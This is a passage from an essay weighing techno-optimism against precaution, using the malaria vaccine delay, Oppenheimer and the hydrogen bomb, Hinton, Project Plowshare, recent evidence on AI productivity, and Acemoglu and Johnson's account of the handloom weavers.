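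Clancy knows that his examples do not all favour building new technology. The Manhattan Project used Teflon in its seals, and nobody reviewing a chip made for video games could have listed the dangers of language models. He says that economists of innovation, himself included, had more or less assumed that scientific progress is good. He began to question this when he considered that faster science would hasten the arrival of a cheap genetic technology that might let a small group engineer a pandemic. Unforeseeable uses are therefore a reason to prefer trial over prior approval only where a failed trial does limited damage and people can stop it.

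### What delay costs

Techno-optimists also argue that caution has victims whom nobody counts. A rough example uses WHO's figures. Of the 4.9 million children under five who died in 2024, 2.3 million were newborns, which leaves 2.6 million. Malaria killed 17% of these older children, or about 440,000. Suppose that a new vaccine would eventually prevent half of those deaths, and that regulators take two extra years to approve it:

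lives lost = years of delay × lives saved per year at full use = 2 × 220,000 = 440,000

A slow rollout does not change the result, because the delay postpones every stage of the rollout by two years. The calculation assumes that without the vaccine, malaria would keep killing as many children as it does now, and that nothing better replaces the vaccine.

Nobody could name the 440,000 children, but if the vaccine injured a child, newspapers could print her photograph and her parents could sue. An official who fears blame will therefore worry more about approving a bad product than about delaying a good one, even when delay kills more people.

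The calculation should also include the deaths that the extra review might prevent. If the review had a one in ten chance of catching a fatal flaw, that flaw would have to kill more than 4.4 million people for the review to save lives on average. A vaccine is very unlikely to kill that many people, but for a technology that might, the same calculation supports waiting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a similar calculation for superintelligence, using years of life expectancy.

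WHO recommended wide use of the first malaria vaccine, RTS,S, in October 2021, six years after European regulators gave it a favourable opinion. WHO had wanted pilot programmes first because, in the trials, vaccinated children had more cases of meningitis and cerebral malaria, and more of the vaccinated girls died. None of these warning signs reappeared in the pilots, which began in 2019, and deaths from all causes fell by 13% among children old enough for the vaccine. In hindsight, the delay led to many deaths. But officials had reason to hesitate in 2015, and parents might have refused a vaccine with an unexplained death rate among girls.

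### Technology as the remedy for technology

New technology often repairs the damage that older technology did. Chemists found substitutes for the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer, and catalytic converters removed most of the poisonous gases from car exhausts. Techno-optimists conclude that stopping progress would not have made the world safer, since people would still be using the old refrigerants and breathing the fumes if inventors had stopped work in 1970.

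The argument that later inventions can repair the harm done by earlier ones is a strong reply to anyone who wants to halt technological development. It is a weaker reason to accept a new harm, because repair can take decades and often needs a law as well as an invention. Phasing out the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, for example, took an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987. American drivers began buying leaded petrol in 1923, and the last country to sell it for cars, Algeria, stopped only in 2021. By then lead had damaged the brains of several generations of children, and switching to unleaded petrol could not reverse that damage.

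### Andreessen, Crawford and Danaher

Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) makes most of these arguments in their boldest form. He cites Nordhaus's figure and concludes that innovation in a free market is inherently philanthropic, because society receives about fifty times as much of the value as the inventor keeps. He believes that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology created. He applies the argument from delay to AI, writing that allowing deaths that faster AI development would have prevented is "a form of murder". He lists the precautionary principle, tech ethics and risk management among the ideas he calls enemies.

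Andreessen cannot use Nordhaus's ratio to show that a new technology does good, because the ratio only describes how producers and customers divide a gain once there is one. The charge of murder similarly assumes, without showing, that the faster programme would have saved those people and would not have killed others.

Jason Crawford, who founded The Roots of Progress, offers a more qualified defence of progress. In "Why I'm a Proud Solutionist" (2021), he distinguishes two kinds of optimism, expecting events to go well and believing that we can make them go well. Someone can be alarmed about where events are heading and still be confident that we can change them. Crawford's example is the chemist William Crookes, who warned in 1898 that the world would run short of nitrogen fertiliser and so of wheat, and urged chemists to extract nitrogen from the air. Within about fifteen years a German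 factory was doing it. Crawford also treats safety as a part of progress that people have to work for. He therefore presumes that we should tackle problems, often with new technology, but not that any given product is safe.

John Danaher lists what either of them would have to prove. An optimist has to defend the facts, the values and the overall judgement, and also show that technology plays a key part in making the good prevail. Danaher then considers five criticisms: that optimists have the wrong values, that people get used to each gain and want more, that the gains use up resources they depend on, that optimism is irrational, and that technology is not enough by itself. He concludes that strong techno-optimism fails, and he defends a modest version.

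The criticisms apply more to some of the benefits that optimists cite than to others. People get used to faster phones, but it is much harder to believe that the fall in child deaths means little because parents now expect their children to live. Andreessen's case is strongest when it relies on gains like this, which almost everyone values, and weakest when it treats all growth as equally good.

### Who should have to prove what

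In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the policy analyst Adam Thierer made the best-known argument for leaving the burden of proof with objectors. He holds that the law should allow experiments with new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm, and that society can deal with most problems when they appear.

The precautionary principle, which has weaker and stronger forms, supports the opposite answer. The Rio Declaration, signed by governments in 1992, says that where damage might be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against it. The Wingspread Statement, written by activists and scientists in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the new activity.

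The best argument for precaution is that dealing with problems when they appear can mean dealing with them too late. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) recalls a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, governments could control it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control is expensive and difficult. British factory inspectors reported the dangers of asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last kinds of asbestos until 1999. By contrast, Frances Kelsey at the US drug regulator refused to approve thalidomide in 1960 and 1961 without better evidence. Elsewhere, the drug caused malformations in more than 10,000 babies.

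Critics of precaution say that such cases are rarer than false alarms. Hansen and Tickner tested this for the European Environment Agency in 2013 by reviewing 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They found that only four clearly were. That undermines the critics' list, but it does not show that the other 84 alarms were all correct, because the evidence in some cases was still unsettled. It is also hard to prove that a product never allowed on the market would have been safe.

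Thierer's side can reasonably reply that refusing a technology also carries risks, so a strict rule against risky choices would forbid the refusal too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed this argument in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Germany closed many of its nuclear power stations after the Fukushima accident of 2011, largely as a precaution. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2019) estimated that the fossil fuels burned in their place caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year through air pollution.

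Sunstein's objection defeats the strict version of the principle but mostly not the Rio version, because that version applies to serious or irreversible damage and calls for cost-effective measures. Thierer accepts restrictions when someone has shown that serious harm is likely. His position and the Rio version still differ on how to act before anyone has good evidence either way. The presumption in favour of building is reasonable for a new photo-editing program, which its maker can quickly withdraw. It becomes harder to defend as the possible damage becomes more serious and less reversible.

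### What AI has delivered by late 2026

People who sell AI often describe its benefits in terms of activity, such as the amount of code it writes, but the presumption in favour of building depends on outcomes that people value. Software is a good field for comparing activity and outcomes because programmers leave records at every stage of their work.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. They found that developers using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, recorded 180% more changes to their code, but the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of finished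 releases by only 30%.

They explain the shrinking effect with a model of bottlenecks. Each stage of the work combines what comes from the stage before with human effort, such as checking. If the earlier stage produces *A* times as much while human effort stays the same, the next stage produces *G* times as much:

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how much the stage depends on the material coming in, and σ measures how easily extra material can replace human effort. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Autocomplete multiplied the lines of code changed by 3.28. The formula predicts that this would multiply the number of files by 1.54, and the measured figure was 1.51. In the model, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised, and they chose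 θ and σ to fit these same results, so the close match is not independent support for it. They also found that newer tools help directly with some of the later stages, which could narrow the gap.

All this software has brought its users little measurable benefit. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than before. The share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps were also roughly flat. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data cannot separate these explanations. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit might be.

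Even the effect on individual programmers is uncertain. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI tools. METR repeated the work with newer tools but judged the data unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI (METR, 2026). It thinks the tools probably speed people up more than they did a year earlier. The refusals show that programmers like the tools, which is a benefit of a kind, but don't measure how much more they produce.

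Medicine offers results closer to what patients care about. In the MASAI trial, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening or to screening in which AI helped radiologists read the scans. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings by radiologists. It had no more cancers that were missed at screening and appeared before the next appointment, with 1.55 per thousand women against 1.76 under standard screening. That small difference could be due to chance, and the trial has not shown that fewer women die, but it established that the AI saved scarce labour without letting more cancers through.

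Techno-optimists can fairly say that it is early. The economic historian Paul David showed in 1990 that American factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until their owners redesigned the buildings around the motors. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer gives a similar explanation for software, where teams still work in ways that predate AI. He suggests smaller teams and more people on the final stages. If he is right, releases and downloads should start to catch up with the code as companies reorganise. His data on the newest tools cover barely a year.

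## The charge that developers build first and find reasons afterwards

Many developers were confident about the benefits of AI long before there was much evidence of them. Critics suggest that these developers wanted to build it anyway and came to believe in the benefits because they needed a reason. These critics most often quote a remark that Robert Oppenheimer made under oath, while answering the accusation that he had been too reluctant to build a weapon.

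### What was "technically sweet"

In the spring of 1954, the United States Atomic Energy Commission held a hearing to decide whether J. Robert Oppenheimer should keep his security clearance. His accusers pointed to his communist friends before the war and to his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. He lost the clearance, and the government annulled that decision in 2022. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) contains an abridged transcript of the hearing. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," Oppenheimer told the board, and you argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded. He said that this was how it had been with the atomic bomb. But the board was asking about the hydrogen bomb, and the "technically sweet" thing he had in mind was a 1951 design for that bomb.

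Oppenheimer had advised against the weapon two years before that design. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the Commission asked its scientific advisers, whom he chaired, whether to respond with an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which gets its energy by fusing light atoms. In the design of the time, an ordinary atomic bomb would heat a mass of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until it ignited, with some tritium added to help it ignite. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Once the ignition worked, the builders could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding more deuterium, which is cheap.

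None of the members present endorsed the all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the bomb should never be produced and might become a weapon of genocide. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the United States to invite other countries to renounce it too. President Truman overruled them in January 1950. Herbert York, who later ran one of the two American laboratories that designed hydrogen bombs, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advice had been basically correct.

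By 1951, according to Oppenheimer, the programme had plenty to do but no end in sight. Then Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found another approach, in which radiation from the atomic bomb squeezes the fusion fuel before it ignites. Gordon Dean, then chairman of the Commission, told the hearing that Teller presented the idea that June at a two-day meeting at Princeton, where the country's leading weapons physicists worked through it at a blackboard. Everyone left enthusiastic, Dean said, and Oppenheimer was "almost thrilled". Within four days Dean had committed the Commission to a new plant he had no budget for. The United States tested the device in November 1952.

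The reasons Oppenheimer gave in 1949 do not easily explain this change of mind. He told the hearing that the committee had objected because it did not like the weapon, not because it could not be made. If so, the new design answered none of the objections, and a weapon of genocide that works is worse than one that may not. Yet when Gordon Gray, the board's chairman, asked whether his concern had grown as the bomb became more practicable, Oppenheimer said the opposite was true. He said the 1951 programme was so sweet technically that nobody could argue about it, and the only questions left were what to do with the bomb once they had it. He also said that his committee's later reports never mentioned the moral issues.

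Oppenheimer's reversal has other explanations. Truman had already decided, so the committee's job was now to advise on how to build the bomb. War had broken out in Korea, which led the physicist Hans Bethe to put aside his own reservations. Soviet physicists could find the same design that American physicists could, and Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* attributes Oppenheimer's reversal largely to his belief that a Soviet bomb was inevitable. His opposition had also never been quite as firm as the 1949 report suggests. Nine days before the report, he wrote to James Conant, a fellow committee member, that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon, and that he doubted whether "the miserable thing" would work or could reach a target except by ox cart. In 1954 he was facing accusations of obstructing the hydrogen bomb, so it helped him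 to say that he had stopped arguing as soon as he saw a good design.

Oppenheimer had talked about motive before, when nobody was accusing him of anything. In November 1945 he gave a speech, *We are not only scientists; we are men, too* (Oppenheimer, 1945), to the scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. He listed fear of a German bomb, the wish to shorten the war, curiosity and a sense of adventure as motives for the work. Then he said that beneath all these the work had been a necessity, because a scientist believes it is good to find out how the world works and "cannot stop such a thing". He offered this as a justification as well as a description, much as Vannevar Bush had defended free curiosity a few months earlier. Together, the two statements are fairly good evidence that Oppenheimer thought technical appeal could lead scientists to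 go ahead despite their doubts, but they don't show that it was his only or main motive.

### Hinton and the usual arguments

The New York Times reported in May 2023 that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks led to today's AI, used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's line when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, but that he had stopped doing so.

Hinton had given a similar answer in 2015, at a Royal Society conference in London. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes his conversation there with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who had warned about superintelligence. Hinton said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then. "I could give you the usual arguments," Hinton answered, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

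Hinton's remark is closer to a confession than anything Oppenheimer said, because Hinton mentioned the public justifications and then dismissed them as not his real reason. He made it in conversation as the conference was ending, when he thought that AI would not arrive before 2070. In 2023 he revised that estimate sharply, left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and said that a part of him regretted his life's work. He told the Times that he consoled himself with the thought that "somebody else would have" done it, which Fortune (2023) also quoted. Until he left, the appeal of discovery had kept him at work for years in which he already expected governments to misuse the results.

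Hinton has also said that he often didn't enjoy his work. In a New Yorker profile, *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, he says that he never had to force himself to do woodwork but always had to force himself to do science, because his family expected him to succeed at it: "There was joy in it, but it was mostly anxiety." Both remarks may be true, since a discovery can be thrilling even if the years before it were not. But explaining AI development by fun alone leaves out ambition and the fear of failing, which can be at least as strong a reason to keep working on a project.

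More recently Hinton has blamed money. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* that Hinton told an audience in New York that someone with stock options, who wanted to get to a trillion dollars quickly, would build a huge computer "and get on with it", whereas someone interested in the future of humanity might try many different approaches. His claim is about companies in a race, where curiosity is a weaker explanation. It may explain why a professor spent decades on neural networks when few good universities would work on them, but it explains much less about why investors now pay for data centres.

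### From an absorbing problem to a set of reasons

People who quote Oppenheimer and Hinton usually have a sequence of events in mind, though they seldom set it out. It has four steps:

1. A problem absorbs someone.
2. They commit time, money and reputation to solving it.
3. Their career and their idea of themselves come to depend on the work.
4. Somebody asks what the work is for, and they look for reasons to defend it.

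Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, gave the best-known description of building first in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He had watched young programmers work for twenty or thirty hours at a stretch, sleep on cots beside the machine and forget to wash. He compared these compulsive programmers to gamblers. He thought a hard-working professional wants to solve the problem, while a compulsive programmer mainly sees it as an opportunity to use the computer. When a program failed, the compulsive programmer would patch it, then patch the patch, and seldom ask whether the design was wrong.

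Weizenbaum was describing what he had seen, without counting anyone, and he regarded these programmers as a distinct type, not typical of the profession. The people who run AI companies have to raise money and answer to customers, so they cannot be much like his sleepless programmers. Still, he recognized that a person can work extremely hard on a problem without caring much whether its solution is useful, and the rest of the sequence depends on this.

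Bethe's 1954 testimony illustrates the second step. He had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, and when Oppenheimer's lawyer asked what the scientists there had thought about the moral side of the bomb, he said he was unhappy to admit that he had not paid it much attention. "We had a job to do and a very hard one," he said. By his account, they started to think about the implications only when the bomb fell on Japan, or perhaps a little before. He attributed the delay to the difficulty of the job and didn't mention taking pleasure in it.

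Evidence for the third step comes from Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks. In August 2023 he published an essay on his website about how AI researchers react to the possibility of catastrophe. He had known the arguments for years but had not taken them seriously until ChatGPT made him think that human-level AI might be close. He wrote that the conclusion was hard to accept because it meant questioning the value of his work and his sense of himself as someone doing good, and that people in that position tend to dismiss such thoughts or take comfort in arguments that excuse them.

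The fourth step can happen without anyone lying. Powerful technologies nearly always have some good uses, so a researcher who looks for them will find them. The bias comes from looking only for benefits. She may list ten real benefits without having spent even an afternoon on how the project might do harm.

Each step is plausible, but the evidence for each comes from different people, and no case above includes all four steps. The famous quotations are also a biased sample, because nobody collects remarks by engineers who saw something technically sweet and left it alone. In 1971, for example, the biochemist Paul Berg put off an experiment that would have placed genes from a monkey virus into bacteria, after other scientists told him it might be dangerous. Experiments and surveys are needed to find out how often developers behave like Berg and how often like Oppenheimer.

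### When the reason goes away

Outsiders can test this charge in particular cases by looking at what a group does when its stated reason for the work no longer holds. If that reason was keeping the work going, the group should stop, or at least pause to consider whether it has another. If the work continues as though nothing had happened, something else was keeping it going.

To use this test fairly, we need a reason that people gave before or during the work, a date by which it no longer applied, and some evidence that they knew this. We also need to ask whether they had a new reason and had examined it, because people may have excellent grounds for continuing a project they began for a different purpose. We therefore learn more when someone stops than when someone carries on, since a person who gives up an absorbing project because its purpose has gone has shown that the purpose mattered.

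The classic case is Los Alamos, where many of the scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In November 1944, American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that the German project had made no real progress, though few people at Los Alamos heard of this at the time. By the time Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, everyone knew that there would be no German bomb.

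Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, learned late in 1944 that the Germans had given up their bomb project. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In "Leaving the Bomb Project" (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 1985), he wrote that his whole purpose in being there was gone. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience before the bomb was ready.

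Rotblat also asked his colleagues why they were staying. The most common reason was curiosity. These scientists wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others said that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and a few were afraid that leaving would damage their careers. Rotblat wrote that all of these people were a minority who had scruples, and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

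Richard Feynman, then in his twenties, was among those who stayed. In a 1981 BBC interview, he said he had joined because of the German danger, and that when Germany was defeated it never occurred to him to reconsider. "I simply didn't think," he said. He regarded this as a moral failure. The failure he described was forgetting why he was there, more than staying itself, since he might have found a good reason to stay if he had thought about it.

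The laboratory as a whole did not slow down after the German surrender. Oppenheimer told the 1954 hearing that the tempo did change, "but it was upward", and that he doubted they had ever worked harder than in the months between the surrender and Hiroshima. General Groves, the project's military head, rejected some design changes because they would cause a delay, and any delay was unacceptable.

So the work sped up after the original reason had lapsed, but the war with Japan makes this less clear a failure of the test than it looks. That war was still killing thousands of people, and Oppenheimer said that he and his colleagues wanted the bomb ready before it ended so that it would be available if needed. The government had also never built the bomb only against Germany, and its planners were already discussing a Japanese target in May 1943. Many of the scientists had lost their own reason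 for building the bomb, but the government that funded the laboratory still had one.

The scientists hardly examined the new reason, which counts against them. In June 1945 Oppenheimer sat on a panel of four physicists who advised the government on whether to use the bomb. "We didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan," he recalled. They did not know whether the Japanese might surrender without an invasion, but officials had told them that one was inevitable, and they had that in the back of their minds. At Los Alamos he heard very little talk about whether to use the bomb. The project's physicists in Chicago, who had largely finished their part of the work by then, discussed it far more. This contrast fits Bethe's explanation that people with a hard job still to do don't stop to question it, although the Chicago group also included some unusually political scientists.

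### Project Plowshare

A search for the hydrogen bomb's benefits did come after its invention. In 1949 the General Advisory Committee wanted the government to tell the public that the weapon had "no known or foreseen nonmilitary applications". In 1957, with the weapon already in the arsenal, the Atomic Energy Commission started Project Plowshare to look for such applications. Teller, the project's most energetic advocate, and his colleagues hoped to use nuclear explosives to dig canals and harbours, free natural gas from rock and generate power underground.

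Plowshare's scientists carried out 27 nuclear tests between 1961 and 1973. The first, in a bed of salt in New Mexico, was meant to show whether engineers could draw useful heat from the cavity, but radioactive steam escaped from the shaft. The next year a hydrogen bomb blast in Nevada moved about 12 million tons of earth, left a crater nearly 400 metres wide and spread fallout over several states. A plan to blast a harbour in Alaska collapsed after nearby Inupiat and biologists working for the Commission objected. Three explosions in New Mexico and Colorado released natural gas, but it was slightly radioactive and no company would sell it. In 1970 a presidential commission advised against relying on nuclear explosives for a new canal across Central America. In 1977 the government ended the programme, which had led to no commercial use.

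The Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, said openly in 1958 that one purpose of Plowshare was to make world opinion more favourable to developing and testing weapons, by drawing attention to peaceful uses of nuclear explosions. This is an especially clear case of justifying a technology after the fact. The engineers who worked on Plowshare were probably still sincere, and their hopes weren't absurd, since in 1966 Soviet engineers used a nuclear explosion to put out a gas-well fire that had burned for almost three years.

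Plowshare also shows that a justification found after a technology is built can still be tested and rejected. The scientists predicted what the explosions would do, set them off and measured the results. The process took twenty years, but when the benefits failed to appear, the government stopped paying. This did not undermine the case for the weapons themselves, because their military justification had never depended on peaceful uses such as digging canals.

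### Why a suspicious motive doesn't refute a reason

Developers can reply that a reason may be sound even if they found it after they started building. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, and chemists accepted the structure because it explained how benzene behaves. Likewise, someone who wants to know whether a technology's benefits are real should look at the trial results, not at how the developer came to claim those benefits.

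This reply is correct wherever there are trial results. With a new technology there are often none, and outsiders have to rely on what the builders say. Motive then matters for a reason that has nothing to do with the fallacy, which is that it affects how much anyone can learn from a builder's statement. Suppose that a listener at first thinks a system is as likely to be safe as not, and then hears somebody call it safe. If *a* is the chance that this person would call a safe system safe, and *b* is the chance that they would say the same of an unsafe one, then

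probability that it is safe = a / (a + b)

A reviewer with nothing at stake might call 90% of safe systems safe, but also 20% of unsafe ones. If a system has a 50% chance of being safe, her approval raises that to 82%. A builder in love with the project might call 95% of safe systems safe, but also 90% of unsafe ones, so his approval raises it only to 51%. He may be right and honest, but he would probably have said the same thing if the system were unsafe. He rarely warns that a system is unsafe, but he does so for 10% of unsafe systems and only 5% of safe ones, so his warning raises the probability that it is unsafe from 50% to 67%. These numbers are invented, but they show why people paid attention when Hinton and Bengio began to warn about their own field. The two could still be wrong, and people can also have motives for sounding an alarm.

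### Purposes that came first

Some developers say their purpose came before the technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he began his career as a biologist, hoping to find better treatments for diseases, including some that he and his family had suffered from. He moved into AI in 2014 because he had become convinced it would eventually be the most effective way to speed up that research. He soon saw serious risks too, began working on them in 2016, and says he is haunted by the question of whether to work in the field at all.

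If this is accurate, Amodei had the goal first and chose the technology to serve it, which is the reverse of the sequence critics describe. Part of the account is easy to check: he did train in biophysics and do research at a medical school before he worked on AI. But he also gives a second reason, which he developed while already in the field, that a company can make the whole industry safer by building carefully. Someone might add a reason like that to rationalise a career he didn't want to leave, or because he had learned more about the risks and changed his plans to deal with them, and readers can't tell from the essay which is true of Amodei.

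Faulty memory is a further difficulty, as Oppenheimer's hearing shows. He testified that Glenn Seaborg, the one adviser who missed the 1949 meeting, had not given his views beforehand. The Commission's lawyer then produced a letter from Oppenheimer's own files in which Seaborg had done so. John Lansdale, the project's wartime security officer, remembered that a story Oppenheimer told him in 1943 involved one contact, but the transcript of their conversation had three. Lansdale called this "a curious trick of memory" and could not explain it. Both men were testifying under oath about matters they had good reason to remember. Motives are harder to remember than letters because they can't be seen, and people tend to recall their earlier reasons in the light of what they believe now.

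Critics must also question the recollections that support their charge. Amodei was describing a decision twelve years old and had a company to defend. Feynman was looking back 36 years and Rotblat 40, and both had come to hate what the bomb had led to. Regret may lead people to exaggerate how thoughtless they were, just as pride may lead them to exaggerate their sense of purpose. Rotblat did leave, which gives some support to his explanation, but he was also desperate for news of his wife in Poland, and he and his superiors agreed to give that as the reason at the time.

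Letters and minutes from the time of a decision are better evidence, and so is what people do when their stated reason stops applying. The second kind will be hard to get from Amodei's original purpose, because disease isn't going to end the way the German bomb project did. But Amodei also gives a reason that could stop applying. He writes that Anthropic believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Los Alamos never had such a commitment on record in advance. But the company would have to reach this conclusion about its own work, and if Bengio is right, researchers find that the hardest conclusion to accept. Outsiders could hold a developer to such a promise more easily if the developer also named the findings that would change its mind.

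## The view that the direction of technology matters more than its speed

Arguments about progress are often about whether technology should move faster or slower. *D. Acemoglu and S. Johnson, Power and Progress* (Caprettini, 2023), a review of the best-known recent book on the subject, compares this to driving a car whose accelerator and brake work but whose steering wheel is locked. A third group of writers thinks people can change technology's direction. They hold that technology is neither good nor bad as a whole, and that who gains from a machine depends on how people design it, who owns it and what they use it for.

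The historian Melvin Kranzberg said that technology "is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral," and Schneier on Security's *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* (2025) applies this to AI. The denial that technology is neutral separates this view from the familiar claim that a tool is only as good as its user. If Kranzberg is right, a decent user can't always make up for a bad design.

### How output can rise while wages fall

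The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson attack a belief that they call the "productivity bandwagon", which is that any machine that raises output will sooner or later raise wages too. Their objection is easiest to see in an identity that holds for any firm or country:

wage = labour's share of output × output per worker

Suppose each worker at a firm produces goods worth £100 a week and labour's share is 60%, so the wage is £60. A new machine raises output per worker to £150, but it takes over so many tasks that labour's share falls to 30%. The wage then falls by a quarter, to £45, even though output per worker has risen by half.

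The share can fall because employers decide whether to hire based on how much one more worker would add to output, which economists call marginal productivity. In a factory where machines do nearly everything, output per worker, or average productivity, is high, but another worker would add very little. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, point out that average and marginal productivity rise in proportion under the Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula for an economy's output, so anyone who uses it has already assumed the bandwagon.

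Automation can still raise wages. It may make a product so cheap that sales grow and firms hire more people for the tasks machines can't do, or it may create new tasks, such as designing and repairing the machines. The worst case is what Acemoglu and Johnson call a "so-so technology", which replaces workers but saves the firm little money, so there is hardly any extra wealth to create jobs elsewhere. They add that workers need some bargaining power, because otherwise their employers may keep the gains even when labour is in demand.

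### The cotton weavers

Acemoglu and Johnson's main historical case is the British cotton industry, where the first wave of machines helped the weavers. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early eighteenth century, but only 300 hours by about 1795. The cheap yarn increased demand for weavers, who still worked on handlooms at home, so their earnings rose and many former spinners became weavers.

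Then factory owners began to install power looms. The figures below come from the wage and employment series that Acemoglu and Johnson use. Wages are in old pence (240 to the pound).

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers' weekly wage | 240d | 99d |
| Factory workers' weekly wage | 121d | 124d |
| Number of handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Number of factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
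| Average wage of both groups | about 200d | about 108d |

In fourteen years, weavers went from earning twice as much as factory workers to earning a fifth less. A parliamentary committee calculated in 1835 that a weaver's weekly income could buy an average of 281 pounds of basic foods around 1800, but only 103 pounds by the early 1820s. Over the same period, cotton grew into one of Britain's largest industries.

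The economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the distress of weavers persuaded him. This is plausible, but nobody has found a document in which he says so.

They also draw on the historian E. P. Thompson, who thought wages were only part of the loss. Weavers at home had chosen their own hours and worked alongside their children, and many gave this up for a factory only when they were desperate. They had few ways to resist. Fewer than one man in ten could vote, the law stopped workers from bargaining together, and factory owners agreed not to hire anyone who had left a neighbouring mill.

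### What economic historians dispute

The dates are a problem for this account. Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813, and only about 11,000 people wove in factories in 1820. An older history, *The Industrial Revolution*, says that machinery cannot explain the weavers' distress around 1813 because the power loom was still at an early stage. Weaving was also easy to learn, and 56,000 more people were doing it in 1820 than in 1806, which would have pushed wages down even without machines. Power looms explain why wages never recovered after 1820 much better than they explain the initial fall.

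Other historians doubt that machines held down wages in the country as a whole. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, found that labour's share of national income rose slightly, from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860. Profits also took a larger share, but at the expense of landlords' rents. Between 1770 and 1820 output per worker grew by only 16% and real wages by 12%, so Crafts attributes the slow growth of wages to the slow growth of output per worker. Workers still fell behind for some decades after 1820, because the cloth they made became cheaper and the food they bought mostly did not.

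Crafts and Mills (2020), in *The Race Between Population and Technology*, blame population growth for the slow rise in wages. People were marrying younger and fewer were dying in epidemics, so many more workers were competing for jobs. In their model, without these changes, real wages would have grown by 1.15% a year between 1780 and 1840 instead of 0.15%. Over sixty years, they would have nearly doubled instead of rising by 9%. The model leaves out any effect of population on invention, and Crafts and Mills suggest treating its results as reference scenarios rather than confident predictions. Even the 0.15% is uncertain, because it depends on the price index used. Real wages rose by 12% over the period in Feinstein's series and by 46.5% in Clark's.

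None of these historians denies that the weavers were ruined. The case therefore supports only the claim that a machine can make an industry richer and leave most of its workers poorer for the rest of their lives, even if labour as a whole keeps its share. People often draw a broader conclusion from it.

Acemoglu and Johnson also write that the harsh factories and falling demand for labour "were choices", but they have less evidence for this. They can show that things went differently after about 1850, when railways and engineering created new kinds of work and more men gained the vote and joined unions. But Caprettini, who thinks the idea is probably true, complains that their book describes few of the paths that societies could have taken and didn't. Allen (2018) argues in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* that the weavers' high earnings in the 1790s made a labour-saving loom worth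 developing. If so, inventors were responding to prices, and nobody chose the outcome. But governments can change prices, through taxes and subsidies for example, so Allen's finding also suggests how a government might have steered technology.

For AI, Acemoglu and Johnson want tools that give workers better information and new tasks, and they fear that companies will mostly automate jobs and monitor the remaining workers. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, put more weight on ownership. They want society to treat AI as a commons and to favour tools that people direct rather than systems that act on their own. They also argue that developing advanced AI in an economy devoted to growth would mean training it to pursue growth. That doesn't follow, since a company that wants profit may train a system to do something different,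 such as answer medical questions. Their point about who collects the profit doesn't depend on this claim.

### Winner's bridges

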